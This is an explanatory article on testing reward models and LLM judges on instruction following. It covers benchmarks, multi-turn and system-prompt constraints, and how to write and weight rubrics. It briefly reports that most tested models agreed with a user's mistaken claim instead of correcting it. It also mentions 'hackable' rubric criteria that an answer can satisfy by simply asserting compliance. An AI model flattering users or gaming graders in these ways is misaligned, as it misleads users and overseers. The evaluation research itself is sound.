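# Evaluating reward models on instruction following with rubric-based grading

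## What reward models do and why instruction following tests them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers. It takes an instruction and an answer and returns a number or a verdict, which developers use in place of human judgement when there are too many answers for people to read. Researchers call the language model that writes the answers the policy model. Reward models became a standard part of AI development through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that helped turn text predictors into chat assistants such as ChatGPT.

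Instruction following means doing what a request specifies, including its limits on length, format and content. To test a reward model on it, researchers collect answers whose compliance they already know, score them with the reward model, and count how often the more compliant answer gets the higher score. Testing an evaluator this way is usually called meta-evaluation.

Instruction following is a good test of reward models because people can agree on which answer is right. Annotators often disagree when they compare chat answers on general quality. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites agreement rates of 66% and 63% for two widely used datasets, where chance would give 50%. On the paper's own pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it, expert annotators agreed 94% of the time. With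 agreement this high, a reward model's low score is more likely to reflect its own errors than the annotators' taste.

### Training and selection

RLHF has three steps, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. First, people write good answers to sample prompts, and developers fine-tune a language model on those answers. Next, people rank several model-written answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the policy model writes new answers, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how much the policy model can change to raise its scores.

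The other main use is best-of-N selection. The policy model generates N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the top one. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this leaves the policy model unchanged, and that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques to use more computation on a query. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists this use alongside the other two.

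If a reward model overrates a charming answer that contains a forbidden ingredient, the mistake spoils one output in best-of-N. In RLHF, the policy model learns to produce more answers of that kind.

### The shopping-list conversation

The operator of a cooking assistant might write "at most 80 words" in the system prompt, a standing instruction set before the user arrives. In turn 1, the user says they are vegetarian. In turn 2, they ask for a numbered shopping list of at most six items, without nuts. Each of these five requirements is a constraint, and a yes/no question that checks one constraint is a criterion. The five criteria form the rubric for this conversation.

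| Criterion | Question | Where the constraint comes from |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | Is the answer at most 80 words long? | System prompt |
| c2 | Is every item vegetarian? | Turn 1 |
| c3 | Is the list numbered? | Turn 2 |
| c4 | Does the list have at most six items? | Turn 2 |
| c5 | Is the list free of nuts? | Turn 2 |

A few lines of code can check c1, c3 and c4. The other two require some knowledge of food, since a jar of pesto may well contain cashews even though the word "pesto" doesn't indicate it. An evaluator can also miss c2 because the final request does not repeat it.

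Suppose the policy model writes two answers. Answer A is a plain list that meets all five criteria. Answer B opens with a friendly line and describes each item nicely, but item four is walnuts, so it fails only c5. The two answers, with a label marking A as better, form a preference pair.

### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models learn from such pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for the outcomes of pairwise comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability. For answers A and B to the same instruction:

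P(A is better than B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are equal. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both does not change it. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning without another score to compare it to.

During training, people's choices are the data, and the developers look for the model weights that make those choices most probable. That amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

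loss = −log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer))

In the shopping list example, the reward model might score A at 0.4 and B at 1.2 early in training, because B sounds friendlier. The gap is −0.8, the predicted probability that A is better is 0.31, and the loss is 1.17 (with natural logarithms). Training pushes r(A) up and r(B) down. If the scores later reach 1.5 for A and 0.7 for B, the gap is +0.8, the probability is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. The strength of the push equals one minus the probability that A is better, so it falls from 0.69 to 0.31 as the model improves.

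Pairwise accuracy, the most common test score, is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. The early model gets this pair wrong and the later one gets it right. Accuracy is cruder than the loss because it ignores the size of the gap between scores, so a gap of 0.01 would count the same as a gap of 0.8.

Ouyang and colleagues collected their pairs by having people rank four to nine answers at a time. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, which overlap heavily. When the team shuffled the pairs into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in one training step fixed the problem.

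### Scalar models, reasoning judges and prompted judges

Three kinds of evaluator appear in today's tests. One is the scalar reward model, which returns a single number. Developers usually build it by adding a small output layer to a language model, which converts the model's internal state at the last token to a score. A scalar reward model can score one answer at a time, and it gives no reasons.

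Developers train a reasoning judge, or generative reward model, specifically to write an explanation followed by a verdict or grade. Scalar models and reasoning judges are both dedicated reward models, whereas an LLM judge is a general-purpose language model given a prompt with grading instructions. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that includes instructions to compare two answers, explain briefly, and finish with a code for A, B or a tie. It also includes a warning against favouring an answer for its length or position. Prompts include such warnings because language models grade inconsistently and tend to favour their own answers.

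Developers of models that solve math problems also use outcome reward models, which estimate whether an answer will be correct, and process reward models, which score each reasoning step. Tests of instruction following make little use of either.

The kind of reward model that works best depends on the test. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. But on instruction following alone, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *IF-RewardBench* that every dedicated reward model they tried was far behind the leading prompted judges. A reward model's general ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well it judges instruction following.

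### Following an instruction and recognising that an answer does

A policy model's ability to follow instructions is easy to confuse with an evaluator's ability to tell whether it did. A policy model that sometimes includes walnuts in a list that should have none has failed at the task, while a reward model that scores the list with walnuts above the one without them has failed at judging. Either failure can happen without the other.

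Two different benchmarks from 2025 are named IFBench, which adds to the confusion. Pyatkin and colleagues built one to test policy models, and Malik and colleagues borrow constraints from it. The other, by Peng and colleagues, tests evaluators on 444 pairs of answers, and Wen and colleagues compare it with their own benchmark.

The two questions are also connected, because many tests of policy models use an LLM judge for grading. Scores from these tests are only as reliable as the judge, so researchers need to evaluate the judge first. Constraints that code can check avoid this problem, but they cover only some instructions.

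### Early history, 2022 to 2024

InstructGPT already had the beginnings of both approaches. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rate each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and, separately, to mark yes or no for whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction. The reward model was trained only on the rankings. It predicted the preferences of labellers in its training set 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The training labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so nobody could have told whether a reward model at 72% was missing constraints or had reached the limit of human agreement. The InstructGPT policy model did follow explicit constraints more often than GPT-3.

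*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark that tests policy models without human or model judges. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more constraints of 25 types, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas, and a short program checks each constraint. GPT-4 met 83.6% of the individual constraints but satisfied every constraint in only 76.9% of the prompts. Any multi-part instruction will produce such a gap, because missing one constraint fails the whole prompt.

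Checking a constraint with code can still give the wrong result. For example, if the instruction is to end an email with an exact sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, a literal text match marks the answer wrong. To reduce such errors, Zhou and colleagues added a looser score that strips formatting and opening or closing lines before checking again, though it sometimes passes answers that should fail.

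*MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) describes how FollowBench, IFBench and ComplexBench then introduced more varied and complex constraints, and how researchers began using code checks directly as a training reward. A developer may therefore not need a reward model for c1, c3 and c4 in the shopping list. The reason to use one is to judge constraints like c2 and c5.

A month before IFEval, Zeng and colleagues published LLMBar, the first of these benchmarks to test the evaluator itself. It contains 419 pairs of answers, including 319 adversarial pairs in which the answer that departs from the instruction has a better tone or a neater format. For the largest adversarial group, the team took an instruction, retrieved a similar but different one from the same dataset, and paired a weak model's answer to the first with a more polished answer to the second. They then discarded every candidate pair for which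 a majority of eight ChatGPT-based verdicts were correct, and checked the rest by hand.

Human experts agreed on 95% of the adversarial pairs they sampled. GPT-4 scored 73.1% with a plain prompt and 82.8% with the best prompt. Three early reward and preference models scored between 31% and 38%, well below chance, which means that polish often led them to prefer the worse response. The team selected these pairs to mislead, so the figures overstate how often such models would fail in ordinary use. Even on the 100 natural pairs, though, the same three models reached only 64% to 70%.

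In the GPT-4 experiments, making the judge reason before its verdict lowered its adversarial accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%, because the reasoning often favoured the better-looking answer. Making it first list what a good answer to that particular instruction needed instead raised accuracy to 82.0%. The gain is small, and judges have changed a great deal since 2023, but the list was an early form of rubric.

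RewardBench, the first general benchmark for reward models, followed in March 2024. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024), Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues gave each model a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and counted a win when the chosen answer scored higher. Random scoring would win half the time. They tested more than 80 models, including chat models trained by Direct Preference Optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model. These chat models still score answers implicitly, and the score depends on how much more likely an answer is under the trained model than under the model it started from.

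RewardBench's Chat Hard section, which drew 419 of its 456 pairs from LLMBar, separated models that scored alike elsewhere. Starling-RM-34B picked the better answer in 96.9% of ordinary chat pairs but only 57.2% of the hard ones. The top model overall scored 96.9% and 76.8%. By then, these models could nearly always tell a good chat answer from a poor one, but they were much less reliable at noticing when a fluent answer had missed the request. LLMBar covers only single-turn exchanges, and RewardBench reused much published material, which leaves RewardBench open to contamination. Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 and Wen and colleagues' IF-RewardBench are the current tests of the same ability.

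### Why one overall score was too coarse

An overall score works reasonably well when an answer is plainly good or plainly bad, but most answers to multi-part instructions fall somewhere in between. Suppose answer C lists seven items but is otherwise perfect. Like answer B, which includes walnuts, it meets four of the five criteria. One annotator might call both "mostly right" and give each 4 out of 5. Another, thinking of a user with an allergy, might give B a 1. Neither has made an error, because nobody told them how to weigh including nuts against listing too many items.

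*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions and scores a model by the fraction of questions answered yes, called the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio. Three experts graded five models' answers to 50 of the instructions, first with a single score from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. The team converted both sets of grades into pairwise results (win, loss or tie) and measured the experts' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.284 with the single score and 0.532 with the questions.

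The difference is large, but the sample is small. The experts also always gave the single score first, so that the detailed questions would not influence their overall impression. They therefore answered the yes/no questions on a second look at the same answers, which may explain some of the extra agreement. Even so, 0.532 is only moderate agreement. The easier half of the benchmark includes questions such as whether a questionnaire is "helpful", on which people can differ as much as they do on an overall score.

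An overall score has another drawback for a reward model, because strengths can offset failures. A warm opening can make up for the points lost to the walnuts, and the final number doesn't show that this happened. Yes/no criteria keep the failure visible but not its size, so an answer of 81 words and one of 300 both fail c1. Averaging the results into a fraction loses some of the detail again, since B and C would each score 0.8.

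Later evidence favours scoring each constraint separately. Wen and colleagues found that judges did better this way than when they compared whole answers, although they were still limited in how well they could spot a violated constraint.

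## Collecting complex, multi-turn and system-prompt instructions

Testing reward models on instruction following requires a varied set of instructions, because a reward model that penalizes a missing numbered list may still score an answer highly when it ignores a preference the user mentioned three turns earlier. The set also needs instructions that policy models sometimes get wrong. If every answer meets every constraint, or every answer misses the same one, the reward model has no better answer to pick.

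Wen and colleagues built IF-RewardBench because earlier test sets consisted mostly of single-turn instructions with constraints that code can check. To cover a wider range, they sorted constraints into seven categories with 54 subcategories, and separately described four ways constraints combine.

### Seven categories of constraint

The examples below adapt the seven categories to the cooking assistant.

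| Category | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Quantities, such as words or items | At most six items |
| Format | Layout and structure | A numbered list |
| Content | What the answer includes or leaves out | No nuts |
| Linguistic | Language, grammar, vocabulary, rhetorical devices | Ingredient names in Italian |
| Style | Tone, genre, narrative perspective | A cheerful tone |
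| Situation | A role or scenario to answer within | Answer as a ship's cook in 1800 |
| Action | A task or behaviour to carry out | Decline questions about medication |

In the shopping-list rubric, c1 and c4 are numerical constraints, c3 is a format constraint, and c2 and c5 concern content. The request for a shopping list is also an action constraint, but no criterion checks it. A thousand instructions of this kind would not test how well a reward model judges style and role-play, the two categories where Wen and colleagues found LLM judges furthest behind people.

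A constraint's category doesn't determine how to check it. "Ten titles, each of at most eight words" is numerical, but a program would first have to identify the titles in the answer.

### Four ways to combine constraints

The four composition types come from ComplexBench. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024) introduced this benchmark because existing ones modelled types of constraint but neglected how constraints are combined.

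- **Single:** one constraint applies. "Write a shopping list."
- **And:** several constraints apply at once. "Number the list and keep it to six items."
- **Chain:** several tasks follow in order, each with its own constraints. "First put the ingredients in a table, then describe the method in three sentences."
- **Selection:** a condition decides which constraints apply. "If the user has mentioned an allergy, open with a warning. Otherwise, open with the list."

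These types can also nest. For example, one branch of a selection can contain a chain. An evaluator can check the constraints in an And in any order. For a chain, it must match each constraint to the right part of the answer, since the three-sentence limit applies to the method and not the table. For a selection, it must first determine whether the condition holds. An evaluator that misses the allergy will penalise a correct answer for opening with a warning.

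### Constraints that carry over, change or expire

In a conversation, an evaluator also has to work out which constraints still hold at the final turn. Two carry over to the shopping list: the 80-word limit from the system prompt (c1) and the vegetarian diet from turn 1 (c2). The diet is easier to miss because the user said they were vegetarian but never asked for vegetarian food.

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) calls this inference memory. In its example, a user looking for a restaurant mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy in passing, and later asks for dessert recipes to make at home. The paper uses "instruction retention" for rules the user states openly at the start, such as never suggesting films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18.

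Constraints can also change. Suppose the user of the cooking assistant writes again after receiving the list. Each row shows a different continuation.

| What the user does next | Effect on the criteria |
|---|---|
| Allows up to eight items | c4 changes from six to eight, and the rest stand |
| Allows eight, then asks to return to the first version | c4 goes back to six |
| Asks for 150 words of cooking tips | The request conflicts with c1, which still stands |
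| Changes the subject and asks for a film about chefs | c2 to c5 lapse, and c1 still stands |

An outdated criterion can reverse a preference label. If c4 still read "at most six" after the user had allowed eight, a correct list of eight items would fail and lose to an answer that ignored the update. Wen and colleagues therefore told annotators to look for "expired constraints" when revising the rubrics.

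MultiChallenge puts returning to an earlier version in a category called reliable versioned editing. Its remaining category, self-coherence, covers whether the assistant stays consistent with what it has already said. For example, an assistant has explained that an e-reader needs registering after it connects to wifi, and the user then says that the only step left is to choose a book. The assistant should correct the user, but most of the models that Sirdeshmukh and colleagues tested agreed instead.

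*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses these four categories and adds others, including one for changes of subject, where the model should ignore the earlier context. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a version for spoken dialogue, adds mid-sentence corrections, such as a request for "six, no, eight items".

Multi-turn test sets can test different skills. In MultiChallenge's instruction retention category, no later message contradicts the opening rule, so an evaluator can succeed without updating a constraint. IF-RewardBench takes 78 of its 202 multi-turn instructions from Multi-IF, which Sirdeshmukh and colleagues describe as focused on format rules that code can verify, such as writing everything in capitals. Length alone is also a poor predictor of difficulty. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found no clear trend in policy models' scores as the number of turns rose, although their conversations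 stop at ten turns and average about 1,230 words.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

When a system prompt conflicts with a user's message, the system prompt takes priority under a convention called the instruction hierarchy. If the user asks for 150 words of cooking tips, the assistant should still stay within the system prompt's 80-word limit. A longer answer fails c1 even if it gives the user what they asked for.

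IF-RewardBench has 247 instructions with system prompts, and 50 of them come from IHEval, a benchmark in which the system prompt and the user often give conflicting instructions. In one example, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, but the user, who asks why Algiers is a good place for a holiday, wants at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The rubric includes only the system prompt's requirement.

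When the system prompt and the user conflicted, most of the judges that Wen and colleagues tested preferred the answer that obeyed the user. This may be partly because the comparison prompt asked which assistant "follows the user's instructions better" and didn't mention that the system prompt takes priority. Anyone who includes such conflicts should state the priority rule to the evaluator, or at least report scores on them separately. Otherwise a low score could mean either that the evaluator misread the answers or that it applied a different rule.

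Most system-prompt constraints involve no such clash. He et al. divide theirs into safety, length and formatting, tone, and language. Their conversations average 11 turns and nearly ten criteria, so the difficulty comes more from keeping track of many standing rules at once.

### From 24,600 instructions to 842

Wen and colleagues collected instructions from 14 public benchmarks and from real users who had agreed to research use. Because chains and selections are scarce in existing benchmarks, they also used DeepSeek-R1 to write new instructions. They took easy requests from a chat platform with more than a million daily users, sampled two to five constraint subcategories for each, and prompted the model to add matching constraints and combine them. DeepSeek-R1 then checked that the results made sense. They generated only single-turn instructions this way, since realistic users are hard to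 simulate over several turns.

| Instructions left | What the team removed to get there |
|---|---|
| About 24,600 | Nothing yet |
| 3,978 | Instructions that failed a length filter, a model's ratings of quality and complexity, a clustering step that picked a representative subset, or a manual check |
| 2,459 | Instructions left over after balancing by category and number of constraints |
| 842 | Instructions with no usable preference pair |

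The cut to 3,978 instructions favours clear, self-contained and demanding requests. The model was prompted to mark an instruction as low quality if it was ambiguous or if answering it would need a search or a tool. The manual check removed contradictory instructions, impossible ones such as requests for images, and ones that needed highly specialised knowledge. These exclusions are sensible for a test that needs firm labels, but they leave out vague requests, tool use and expert fields like medicine, where developers also use reward models.

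Balancing the categories reduced the set to 2,459. This helps with rare constraints, because a random sample of user requests might contain too few selections to measure anything. However, it also means that the average score no longer estimates how often a reward model would be right in ordinary use.

Wen and colleagues' procedure explains the final drop in the number of instructions, though they don't itemise it. For each instruction, a single model wrote eight answers, which the team graded. They kept a pair of answers only if one met every criterion the other met and at least one more, and if two reviewers then confirmed the preference. They dropped any instruction left without a pair, which removed those on which all eight answers succeeded and those on which all eight failed the same criteria.

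The filter probably also favours weaker policy models, whose answers vary more. In the final set, four small open models wrote the answers to 327 instructions, and four leading proprietary models, including GPT-5, to only 107. A reward model that guides a frontier policy model will have to detect a different mix of errors, and Wen and colleagues found that stronger models' answers are harder to judge.

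Of the 842 instructions kept, 538 come from public benchmarks, 204 from real use and 100 from DeepSeek-R1. The tested models may have seen the benchmark instructions in training. Curation cost about $15,000, or roughly $18 per instruction kept.

### Expert-written, real and synthetic instructions

Three other sets each rely on one main source. Meta built AdvancedIF from expert-written conversations. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes ComplexConstraints, a set of dense single-turn tasks written by professionals. Scale AI generated MultiChallenge with language models and had people edit the results. All three teams built their sets to test policy models, so testing a reward model with these instructions still requires generating and grading answers.

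| | AdvancedIF | ComplexConstraints | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,645 | 75 public | 273 |
| Setting | 402 single-turn, 736 multi-turn, 507 system-prompt | Single-turn only | Multi-turn only |
| Criteria per instruction | 6 to 10 on average, by setting | 10 to 40 | 1 |
| Writers | Human experts | Human experts | Language models, then human editors |
| Control of difficulty | Kept only if a model's final answer failed | Pilot against a frontier model | Kept only if at least 3 of 6 models failed |

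For AdvancedIF's multi-turn part, an expert chatted with a model, wrote a final instruction that the model failed to follow, and then wrote the rubric. In one conversation, the user wants 10 to 15 family-friendly songs, rules out the Beatles a turn later, and finally asks for songs that the assistant hasn't suggested before. Because the same person writes the request and the rubric, the criteria should match what that person meant. He et al. acknowledge that prompts chosen because they cause failures may not represent ordinary use, and that the rubrics cover only the final turn, so an earlier mistake can go unrecorded.

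ComplexConstraints puts more requirements into each instruction. In one task, a team of six must furnish an office for £3,000, with a £500 cap for everyone except the boss. The plan must prioritise standing desks and accommodate one employee's medical needs. Desk plants come out of a separate budget, and the answer must be a draft email with prices and totals. The 30 criteria include checks on arithmetic that runs through the whole answer, which few other sets test.

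Mehta and colleagues write that the difficulty "arises naturally" from realistic prompts, but they also describe adjusting it task by task against frontier models. In June 2026, the best model met every criterion on 40.4% of the tasks, a figure that partly reflects this adjustment. With only 75 prompts, a pass rate near 40% has a margin of error of up to 11 percentage points. The top seven models were within seven points of one another, so their ranking may be unreliable.

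ComplexConstraints comes from Surge AI, which sells expert-written data of this kind to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that expert rubrics are worth their cost. The paper calls AdvancedIF "independently developed", but Surge AI said in its announcement of ComplexConstraints that it helped Meta build AdvancedIF, and He, Li and colleagues (2025) name Surge as the vendor in their preprint.

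One of the paper's main results is that training a small model on Surge's companion set of 1,000 prompts raised its AdvancedIF score by 8.4 points. Some of that gain could come from the two sets' shared way of writing prompts and criteria. The 10.1-point gain on MultiChallenge is better evidence that the model improved at following instructions, since another company made that set.

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tests judges, also relies heavily on one source. It gathers instructions from several benchmarks to reduce the bias of any single one, but 2,244 of its 3,486 test items come from AdvancedIF.

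MultiChallenge saved time by using language models to draft conversations for editors to revise. One model planned a conversation designed to make an assistant fail, a second played the user, and a third, drawn at random from six frontier models, played the assistant. The system kept the conversation only if the assistant failed before the turn limit. Editors then needed 73.6 minutes per item, compared with 154.4 minutes to write one from scratch. Over 273 items, that is about 335 hours instead of 700. The editors still changed about a quarter of the text.

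Sirdeshmukh and colleagues concede that selecting items by the failures of six models biases the benchmark against those six. They also left out items whose yes/no question was too hard for an LLM judge, and those items would have been the hardest test of an evaluator.

Instructions selected because models failed them become less difficult as models improve. The best model scored 41.4% on MultiChallenge in January 2025, and Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, now lists GPT 6.1 Sol at about 82%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Scale has since changed the judge and revised the items to make them less subjective. Progress has also been uneven. When the leading models scored around 65 overall, Scale Labs reported a best score of only 57.5 on versioned editing. As scores rise, people testing reward models have fewer failed answers to pair with good ones, unless they use weaker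 policy models or write harder instructions.

*WildIFEval* (2025) avoids artificial difficulty by collecting 77,000 real user instructions, each with several constraints. It therefore covers a wider range of topics than a team of writers would. But the users didn't supply criteria for grading the responses. He and colleagues classify WildIFEval's rubrics as synthetic and note that it covers neither multi-turn conversations nor system prompts.

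Real conversations are the best source for most of the instructions in a new test set. Experts are worth their higher cost for implicit and revised constraints, where the label depends on knowing what the user meant, and synthetic drafting can supply the chains and selections that are rare elsewhere. Testers should record the source of each instruction so that they can report scores by source. It would also help to set aside a random sample of real requests before filtering for difficulty, and to compare the reward model's accuracy on that sample and on the filtered set.

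## Writing a rubric that can be checked

After choosing the instructions, testers need a rubric for each one. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed protocol for writing rubrics by hand. Each of the benchmark's 1,147 answer pairs comes with 2 to 10 yes/no criteria that experts wrote from the instruction alone. Most rubrics have four to six criteria because the team wanted only the essential conditions for a good answer.

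An author can work in six steps:

1. List the explicit constraints from the system prompt and every turn, leaving out any that have expired.
2. Infer the implicit constraints, which the user would expect but did not state.
3. Split the constraints into criteria that each test one thing.
4. Word each criterion as a yes/no question that a grader can settle by reading the conversation and the answer.
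5. Remove criteria that overlap or contradict each other.
6. Try the rubric on sample answers and revise it.

### Finding the implicit constraints

Inferring constraints takes the most judgement. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, explaining blockchain to one's grandparents means avoiding jargon, and a "walking tour for the elderly" needs rest breaks and accessible routes. For *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday digital tasks, the curators decided that a user moving from Florida to Minnesota would need guidance on cold weather.

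Rubric authors can also infer too much from a prompt. One RubricBench user asks "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The rubric requires an answer to point out the missing information, avoid calculating from guesses, and ask for the missing figures. An answer that assumes a 3% rate and calculates a total therefore fails, although some users would rather have a rough figure than a question. Two of the criteria overlap, because an answer that asks for the interest rate has already pointed out that it is missing.

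One way to limit this is to include an implicit constraint only if the user would reject an answer that broke it. A vegetarian would reject a shopping list with ham on it, so c2 belongs in the rubric, but a criterion about seasonal vegetables does not.

### Wording and splitting

Each criterion should be atomic, meaning that it tests exactly one thing. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, explains that otherwise an answer could be both right and wrong under the same criterion. A criterion should also contain whatever the grader needs to know. The guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) replace "Mentions the capital city of Canada" with a version that names Ottawa, so that graders don't have to rely on memory.

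Specific wording can introduce errors. The guidelines for *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, reject "The response is clearly formatted to be easy to read" and recommend "Uses a bullet-point list". The second criterion is easier to check, but it is valid only if the user asked for bullet points. Otherwise, it would wrongly fail a response that uses a clear table.

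For the shopping list, the question "Is the list short, vegetarian and free of nuts?" would be too coarse. A list with walnuts, a list with ham and a list of thirty items would all get a "no", and graders would have to guess what "short" means. Splitting the question gives c2, c4 and c5.

Splitting can also go too far. Suppose the user wants to replace the 100 g of walnuts in a recipe with something nut-free, and asks how much to use. An author might write three criteria:

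- Does the answer name a substitute?
- Does it suggest a nut-free ingredient?
- Does it give an amount?

The answer "Use 100 g of almonds, or try sunflower seeds" passes all three criteria, yet it gives no amount for the sunflower seeds, the only ingredient of the two that the user can eat. The question "Does the answer give an amount for a nut-free substitute?" checks the parts of the request together.

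Mehta and colleagues call the right level of detail "maximum viable atomicity", the smallest unit that is still meaningful. They warn that splitting further can raise the scores of answers that are "confidently wrong in superficially similar ways".

Rubric writers restate what the user wants, and why, before they write any criteria, so that they keep sight of the purpose. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request would favour answers with beginners' vocabulary lists, while one based on the user's intent would include a criterion for whether the help suits an advanced reader.

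### Why authors don't see the answers

Zhang and colleagues hid the candidate answers from their annotators so that hindsight wouldn't shape the criteria. An annotator who had read both shopping lists and liked the friendly one might add "Does the answer describe each item?" The user never asked for descriptions, but the criterion would help answer B, the list with walnuts, so the rubric would repeat the annotator's preference instead of testing it.

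A rubric written without seeing any responses can miss criteria, because people often discover what they want only when they see an answer that lacks it. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), participants who graded model outputs added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted criteria they already had, which the paper calls criteria drift. One participant noticed that some outputs kept hashtags from the original tweets while others mentioned the same things without the hash symbol, and said "it's hard to know until you see it". The author of c5 might likewise not think about coconut until a list includes it.

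Some of this drift may be a reaction to the particular outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that domain experts also added and refined criteria after seeing outputs, and questions whether they had found real requirements or were fitting their criteria to the examples.

Mehta and colleagues accept the risk of having rubric writers read several model answers first. Their rubrics grade new answers from many models, so seeing a few earlier answers can't decide a particular comparison, as it could with a fixed set of preference pairs.

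A reasonable compromise is to write the criteria blind and then revise them using answers that will not appear in the test. Zhang and colleagues tried their rubrics on held-out answers, with spot checks on safety and reasoning tasks. At least three curators per task revised EverydayBench's rubrics until valid alternatives passed and known failures lost marks.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *From Structure to Validity* that the order of these steps matters. They tried model-written criteria for 750 RubricBench pairs on six sample answers per request, ranging from strong to weak. When they selected criteria only by how well these separated the samples and how consistently judges applied them, 17.8% of the selected criteria did not fit the task. Removing off-task criteria first cut that figure to zero and kept about half of the gains in separation and consistency. Accuracy on the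 test pairs rose only from 48.1% with no selection to 49.9% with both steps, so the main evidence for this order is the drop in off-task criteria.

### Reviewing the draft

In RubricBench's protocol, two annotators draft rubrics independently and a senior reviewer merges them. The reviewer keeps the criteria on which the drafts agree and removes any that are subjective, ambiguous or inessential. The merged rubric then gets a final check for contradictions, overlaps and criteria with no basis in the instruction. Requiring agreement removes personal preferences, but it may also remove an implicit constraint that only one annotator noticed. A reviewer should ask about each criterion that appears in only one draft before dropping it.

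*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways a rubric can fail, which work well as a checklist for this review. The examples apply them to the shopping list.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Is the list appealing?" |
| Ungrounded verification | "Does the user's local shop stock every item?" |
| Non-atomic criterion | "Is the list numbered and free of nuts?" |
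| Missing criterion | No question covers the vegetarian diet |
| Misaligned criterion | "Does the answer include a recipe?" |
| Rigid criterion | "Does the list include tofu?" |
| Redundant criteria | "Is it free of nuts?" and "Is it free of walnuts?" |
| Hackable criterion | "Does the answer describe the list as vegetarian?" |
| Miscalibrated weights | Numbering counts for more than nuts |

A language model can't yet replace a human reviewer for finding these faults. Aich and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 480 deliberately damaged rubrics and 60 originals. It gave the right diagnosis 56.7% of the time and classified only 18% of the originals as sound, though some originals may have had real faults.

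An outside expert can also check the draft. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of finance and law tasks, independent experts marked whether they agreed with each criterion, and the agreement rate was 93.9%. This check is better at catching bad criteria than at revealing missing ones.

Finally, the rubric's author can test the wording by changing an answer so that the correct verdict changes. Mehta and colleagues grade a reference answer by hand and check that an LLM judge agrees. They then edit the answer to reverse the correct verdict on one criterion and confirm that the judge's verdict reverses too. For c5, the edit could be replacing walnuts with chickpeas. This procedure exposed a problem with a criterion requiring a poem to "avoid alliteration", because the judge counted the phrase "his heart" as a violation. The judge gave the right verdicts once the criterion specified the repetition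 of initial stressed consonant sounds.

### Four ways to combine the criteria

A finished rubric produces a list of yes/no verdicts, and many uses need a single score. With v equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, and weights w that add up to 1, the general formula is:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

A plain average gives all k criteria the same weight, 1/k. A weighted score gives more weight to the important criteria. An all-or-nothing score is 1 if the answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. If some criteria are must-haves, an answer that fails any of them scores 0, and an answer that meets them all keeps its weighted score.

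Suppose the operator of the cooking assistant gives c5 (no nuts) a weight of 0.4, c2 (vegetarian) 0.3, and the other three 0.1 each, and makes c2 and c5 must-haves. Answer B, the friendly list with walnuts, fails only c5. It scores 0.8 on the plain average, 0.6 with weights, and 0 under both other rules. The table also includes answers A and C from earlier and a new answer D, which is too long, isn't numbered, and has nine items, but contains no meat or nuts.

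| Answer | Fails | Plain average | Weighted | All-or-nothing | Must-have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | c5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | c4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| D | c1, c3, c4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

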